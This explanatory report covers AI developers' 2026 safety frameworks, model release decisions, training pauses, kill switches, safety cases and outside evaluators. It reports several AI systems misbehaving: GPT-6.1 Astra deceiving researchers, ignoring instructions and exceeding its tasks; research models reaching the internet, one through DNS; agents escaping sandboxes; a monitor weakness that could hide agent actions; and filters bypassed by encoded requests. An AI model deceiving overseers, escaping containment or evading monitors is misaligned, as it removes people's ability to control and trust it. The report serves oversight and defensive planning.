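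By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. In a similar attack on an operating system, Astra gave an ordinary account full control.

OpenAI said in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have caught the attempts that Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with those filters switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

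These were OpenAI's own tests, and AISI later got a less reassuring result. In a simulation without OpenAI's cyber filters, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The two sets of tests put the models in different situations, so both results may be right. But a company that judges its own safeguards can miss situations that an outside tester would have tried.

In the Astra case, OpenAI saved time by deciding some things early. It had a definition, tests and a panel ready, so it needed about a day to act on the results. It had not specified the Critical safeguards, and it took another 25 days to declare them sufficient, on top of the work it had begun after the attack in July. If OpenAI had written the Critical standard in 2025, it might have been able to apply it on 7 August. But that standard might have been wrong, because several of the August requirements,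 such as removing shared services that agents could break into, dealt with weaknesses that the attack had just exposed.

On 18 August OpenAI still described revising its framework as future work. It explained Astra's safeguards in blog posts instead, so its staff and the public had no agreed standard to check the safeguards against.

### The release that OpenAI called off

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites the New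 York Times for a similar account.

Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Failing to meet that bar stopped the product. The framework names obedience to instructions as one possible ground for judging a model safe, but OpenAI chooses the pass mark for each release. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the decision from the published rules, and they would not have known if OpenAI had lowered the bar.

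OpenAI had meanwhile stopped training its strongest models again. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. A month earlier, the company had described new controls meant to keep risky jobs off the internet even if one part of the system failed, but once again the written limit was not enforced technically. OpenAI stopped all training of these models for 11 days. This was a much stronger reaction than in June, when staff let a test continue after an alert, although the September event seems to have been smaller.

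OpenAI used the pause in training to test its own defences against teams of AI agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They did not find an easy way to do this without being detected by the company's monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

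Outsiders could only partly check the repairs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

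The company has also begun to write rules for how it trains models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It bases these on safety cases, the detailed, evidence-backed arguments that companies write in industries such as aviation. OpenAI calls the requirement an aspiration for now. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was requiring a safety review at each stage of a model's life, keeping advanced training off the live internet, and still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

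### Why some commitments held

No published threshold delayed either company's release of a model for long. With Opus 4 and Astra, the commitment led the company to add safeguards before releasing the model. The one model whose release OpenAI cancelled outright in 2026 failed a standard that the company had not published.

The record of written thresholds may be worse than it looks. Anthropic kept its commitment with Opus 4 when it had the safeguards ready and could sell the model on schedule. It withdrew its pledge to pause, which might have kept it out of the market for months, before any model had tested that pledge. OpenAI's rule to halt at the Critical level risked a similar delay, and the company continued part of the work. An if-then commitment therefore seems most dependable when the developer has already paid for the safeguards, because keeping the promise then requires little further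 sacrifice.

The two companies also made different exceptions for competition. OpenAI can relax its commitment if a rival has an equally dangerous model, but it must rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's main promise to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that its competitors are behind. With the short leads of 2026, OpenAI's exception would leave more of its commitment in force, because the rival has to act first.

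When the written rules did not apply at all, it was usually because the developers had pictured a different danger or a different stage. Anthropic's thresholds left out hacking, and OpenAI had considered hacking mostly by models in use and less by models being tested. Anthropic filled one such gap with an improvised 24-hour review. A general rule, such as reviewing every model before staff first use it, would have covered these cases without anyone needing to predict the capability.

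### What the law now requires

Company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI notes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the developer sets thresholds, reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and handles the dangers of internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

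The developer still chooses the thresholds, and the law does not require it to promise a pause. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A law of this kind discourages a developer from ignoring its written rules, but not from changing them. Anthropic's own procedure is stricter about timing, because the company has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

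Both companies also keep their legal compliance documents apart from their main safety policies. Anthropic covers SB 53 in its compliance documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law. The legal duty to comply applies most clearly to the compliance documents. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be as easy to withdraw as it was before these rules.

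New York's RAISE Act, which requires a similar review, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it is less certain how far it applies to a model that a developer never releases.

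California comes closest to regulating internal use directly. Large developers there must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. A developer moving at the same pace could give its staff access to a model, discover the model's worst behaviour and announce the model publicly between two summaries.

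## What can be prepared beforehand, and how long each preparation takes

A developer can cut off staff access to a model in minutes and run a first set of tests in days. Moving its research onto sealed machines takes weeks, and protecting the model's weights from the most capable thieves takes years. If a breakthrough is a month away, a developer still has time to run the tests and might be able to move its riskiest research if it starts at once, but it can't secure the weights against those thieves in time.

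Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) give the estimate of years in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They wrote it after a two-day workshop where 20 experts discussed what developers should have ready before AI agents do most AI research. They cite a 2024 study by Nevo and others for the view that stopping the strongest attackers takes "years of concerted effort" and measures far beyond what leading companies then had. They also write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, without breaking this figure down. Some practices have taken less time. Within a month of learning about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools, although it was extending a system it already had.

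At the other extreme, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that stops a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a research job | Up to 35 seconds after the decision | OpenAI |
| Withdraw a model from every customer | Hours | Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 |
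| Run a first set of tests on a new model | One to several days | Anthropic's 24-hour review; OpenAI's tests of Astra |
| Have an outsider attack the internal monitoring | Three weeks | A test at Anthropic, reported by Charnock and colleagues |
| Move research to isolated environments | More than four weeks | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Bring outside evaluators into the company | About five weeks | Anthropic, from its promise in September 2026 to its announcement in October |
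| Require a safety case for research jobs | About six weeks | OpenAI, from its proposal in September 2026 to its rule in November |
| Protect weights against the strongest attackers | Years | Clymer and colleagues, citing Nevo and others |

Most of these figures describe one company on one occasion. The short ones also depend on slow work done earlier. In July, before it announced Control Room, OpenAI took nine days after learning about the attack to shut down the last version of the models involved.

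The testing times given here are what companies have allowed, which may be less than thorough testing needs. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing an April 2025 Financial Times report, reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and pointed to its automated tests.

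### Why weight security has to start first

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the developer has to protect every machine that holds one and watch everyone who has access to them. Clymer and colleagues add that the thief may be the model itself, or may have help from AI agents that the company uses to run its security.

The goal is to have this protection in place before AI agents could improve themselves enough, in about a year and with little human help, to be able to kill tens of millions of people. Nobody knows when or whether that will happen.

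Another of their thresholds may be much closer. They count most research as automated once a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, they say, the company needs tools that can catch an agent starting an unauthorised training run. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. If that held for all its research, the company would lose three quarters of its output by giving up the model and about half by losing half its staff. However, individual gains may not carry over to the research as a whole.

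### Starting each snapshot with the least access

A company can adopt a rule that every new snapshot starts with the least access and gains more only when someone grants it. On its first day, a snapshot might run on an isolated machine, with no internet connection and no passwords, for a testing team of ten. An engineer who wanted it to read the company's code would have to ask, and whoever agreed would sign the decision. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic did nearly the opposite by giving its staff access to promising snapshots.

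The rule matters most when managers are slow to decide. Ordinary permissions let the model keep working in the meantime, and each day of delay uses up part of the window, whereas a low default makes the researchers wait for the decision. The company no longer has to notice a danger and agree on a response before the limit takes effect, so two of the three terms in the earlier time inequality drop out.

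Autonomy limits need a series of levels that a model can move through. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: the system only answers direct requests.
- 1: it uses tools within a single exchange, and a person confirms each use.
- 2: it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- 3: it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world.
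- 4: it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed.

Toh and Jain designed the scale to help decide who outside a company may use a system, but a company could also start every snapshot at level 1 and require separate approval for each step up.

By November, OpenAI had adopted a version of this approach. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and relies most on sealed environments during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave. It also keeps testing those environments with teams of its strongest models to check that the default of no internet access holds.

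### Someone who can stop the model

OpenAI can enforce such permissions with Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that researchers get an ID for each job before starting it. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that Control Room still allows that ID, so cancelling the ID makes further requests fail. OpenAI put the check in that software because researchers often rewrite their experiment code, and a safeguard in that code could easily disappear.

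If Control Room breaks down, requests also fail, so an attacker gains nothing by disabling it. According to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, from the Russian news site The Insider, the system at first covered only research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

The 35 seconds for the shutdown begin only after someone has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's other targets allow 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 more for staff to establish that it is a false alarm, so a serious case could take just over an hour. A monitoring system can also order a stop itself, which would remove most of the delay but interrupt more harmless work.

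CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running after the stop, though it gets nothing more from the model. Malicious software the model already placed on someone else's server would presumably keep running too. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were mistakes.

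In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue, and faster software would not have helped. The company also needs a person with the authority to stop a model, and a deputy for when the model runs overnight and that person is asleep. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where the controllers answer in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to win an argument first. They also cite Toyota's production lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory and no manager may punish them for it.

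They ask each company to publish who holds this authority, since when, and whether anyone has used or tested it under independent observation. They write that until then the authority is "a claim, not a fact". They also think a company that has never stopped anything should say so. But they don't want companies scored on the number of stops, because they consider the number of decisions changed after somebody objected a better sign of control.

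### Access levels for outside users

Outside users can have levels of access too. Toh and Jain credit the researcher Toby Shevlane with structured access, in which a developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then enforce rules, watch for misuse and cut people off. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Anyone could use or download small models made for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger models, with more checks for more capable ones. Only vetted organisations would get the most capable systems, and the developer would keep full records of their use.

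Toh and Jain want an independent body to set the tiers, because nobody checks the result when a developer sorts its own models. The body would have to work quickly. If it needed three months to classify a new model and the developer's lead was six weeks, rivals might release something similar before the body finished.

OpenAI released Astra through levels of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that the first users of its full hacking abilities included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI would not name those companies. It planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident the model helped them without helping attackers too much. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

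A developer can't set up different limits for different groups of customers in a week, because it has to check who its customers are, decide what each group may do and write software to tell the groups apart. OpenAI already had a list of vetted security companies when it decided to restrict Astra, but Anthropic had no comparable list of customers by nationality when the Fable order arrived.

### Plans for taking access back

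Clymer and colleagues, citing 2023 work by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, say a developer should have a plan for responding when its own agents do something suspicious. Under the plan, the developer should first restrict what the agents can access, and shut them down if necessary.

A plan for customers could work in similar steps. Toh and Jain list measures that a developer hosting its own model can take, including limiting how often people use the model, revoking accounts, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that makes a model write attacks on hospital software. The developer might slow down new accounts in the first hour, block questions about that software from everyone except vetted defenders in the second hour, and withdraw the model only if the attacks continue. If the developer wrote the plan in advance, staff would know what evidence justifies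 each step, who decides, and which older model customers can use in the meantime.

Customers have to prepare as well. When OpenAI's monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action before continuing. If another company's software is using the model, the task stops, so that company needs to plan beforehand how to handle a half-finished job.

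### Rehearsals and exercises

A company can rehearse its tests on an earlier snapshot of the model, as Anthropic now plans to do before its next 24-hour review. If a test crashes or a reviewer lacks permission to read the logs, engineers can fix the problem before the review starts. A company can also reuse old failures, as OpenAI did when it replayed its long-running model's misconduct to test a new monitor.

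In a tabletop exercise, managers practise responding to an incident. The organiser describes the incident in stages, and the managers on duty say what they would do and on whose authority. They might hear at ten o'clock that an agent has reached the internet, and at half past that it has someone else's passwords. The exercise can reveal that two managers each thought the other would call the victim, or that nobody has the victim's number. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, provided for safety drills, but no leading AI developer appears to have published the results of one.

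The closest published results come from tests of software. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their filters. The testers got past some of them, for example by writing requests in code, and the companies used what they found to strengthen the filters.

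Such tests would probably not have exposed human mistakes like dismissing the June alert. A company could check for that mistake by inserting a fake alert into a real hacking test and timing how long someone takes to stop the run.

### A safety case before training continues

Under OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026, a developer would need a safety case, or something close to one, before continuing a frontier training run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context, so the argument for a training run would not by itself justify releasing the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

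Suppose the main claim is that the model cannot reach the internet during training. The safety case would divide this into smaller claims, for example, that the machines have no outside connection and that no service they share has one. It would give evidence for each, including the results of attempts to break out, so that a sceptical reader can see which claim looks weak. In the September incident that led OpenAI to stop training, a model contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The Insider reports that OpenAI credited its training monitor with catching the incident. A safety case that listed every route out might have led someone to test DNS.

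OpenAI turned part of the proposal into a rule within six weeks. According to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. But OpenAI decides which cases to approve. It also concedes that AI companies will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried out all of it properly, but was unsure that would be enough.

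*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a broader plan under which all leading developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at a series of thresholds before building stronger models. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. A common rule would address one weakness of the September proposal, under which a company that stops to write a careful safety case may fall behind one that doesn't. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

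### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its first arrangement 33 days later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

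METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove certain narrow kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The disagreement over control is hard to settle in general because details of how a company builds its model may also be evidence of how dangerous the model is.

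Anthropic is giving other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. A middle level of access would let evaluators publish without approval but show them less than METR sees. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version of METR's access as a promise.

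An embedded evaluator saves time when a new model appears. METR has already negotiated its terms, so it could begin work on the first day of internal use, while an evaluator that isn't embedded would still be waiting for a contract and access. But METR has no power to stop the model. Anthropic also chose its own evaluators, which worries some experts.

Another objection is that six people are too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get teams of inspectors, who follow procedures developed over decades. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, and he proposes adding evaluators as the models become more capable.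 Rein's three weeks of work show that even one outsider can find real flaws, but his work provides little evidence about the parts of the system he did not examine.

### What a developer cannot prepare for

A developer can't write a specific rule against an ability nobody has imagined. It may also set no threshold for a danger it has imagined if it doesn't know how to measure that danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "Long-range Autonomy" among the subjects that needed more research before they could qualify for the framework's main safeguards. The following year, OpenAI's long-running model escaped its test environment to obey a contest's instructions. OpenAI had named the general subject in advance but learned about this failure by using the model.

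A developer also can't speed up the discovery of failures that appear only in long use, which Anthropic's 24-hour review missed. It can build the monitor and clear the staff's calendars beforehand, but it still has to wait for those failures to appear.

Supporters of a low default reply that it works against many dangers without anyone having to predict them. Running a model on a machine with no route to the internet keeps it from hacking banks or copying itself elsewhere, whether or not its owners knew it had those abilities. A low default does less against a model that is unusually good at persuasion, because the testing team still has to read what the model writes. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. A low default also gives the developer less experience of how the model behaves in ordinary work, so the developer eventually has to widen access and watch the model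 closely when it does.

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then examined them one by one. Four weeks later many were still waiting, although OpenAI had given priority to moving safety research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers. If a company monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, monitoring would add 10 per cent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share it monitors. OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

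Limits can also burden users in other ways. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted Astra's limits would prevent some organisations from repairing their own systems. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking. A hospital that can't use the model to find its own security flaws may stay vulnerable for longer, so a strict limit can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

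### A developer with a month's notice

Suppose a developer tests a snapshot on 1 March and realises that the finished model, due on 31 March, will be far better at hacking than any model it has built. On the first day, it can restrict the snapshot to a small team on a sealed machine. In the first week, it can name the people who may stop the model and have them practise stopping a harmless job. It can also rehearse its full test suite on the current model that week.

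During the second week the developer can run those tests on the snapshot and ask government testers to do the same. It can also start moving its riskiest research to isolated machines. If the move goes as slowly as OpenAI's did, many jobs will not have been moved by 31 March, so the developer should decide early which ones matter most and leave the others switched off. It must also reserve computing power for monitoring. On 31 March the developer gives the finished model to the small team, and everybody else waits for the results.

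Other preparations would miss the date even if the developer started them on the first day. Outside evaluators would arrive on 3 April at Anthropic's pace, and a rule requiring safety cases would take until 12 April at OpenAI's. The developer might manage without the evaluators or the rule for two weeks if the model stayed with the small team, but it could not safely release the model to selected defenders unless it had already vetted them and built the software to keep everyone else out.

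The developer should have begun protecting the weights years earlier. In a month it can delete spare copies, remove access for most employees and move the remaining copies to its most secure machines, which would stop a careless insider but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service. If it believes such a service would want this model, it can still stop the training run before 31 March, while the weights it holds are those of a weaker model.
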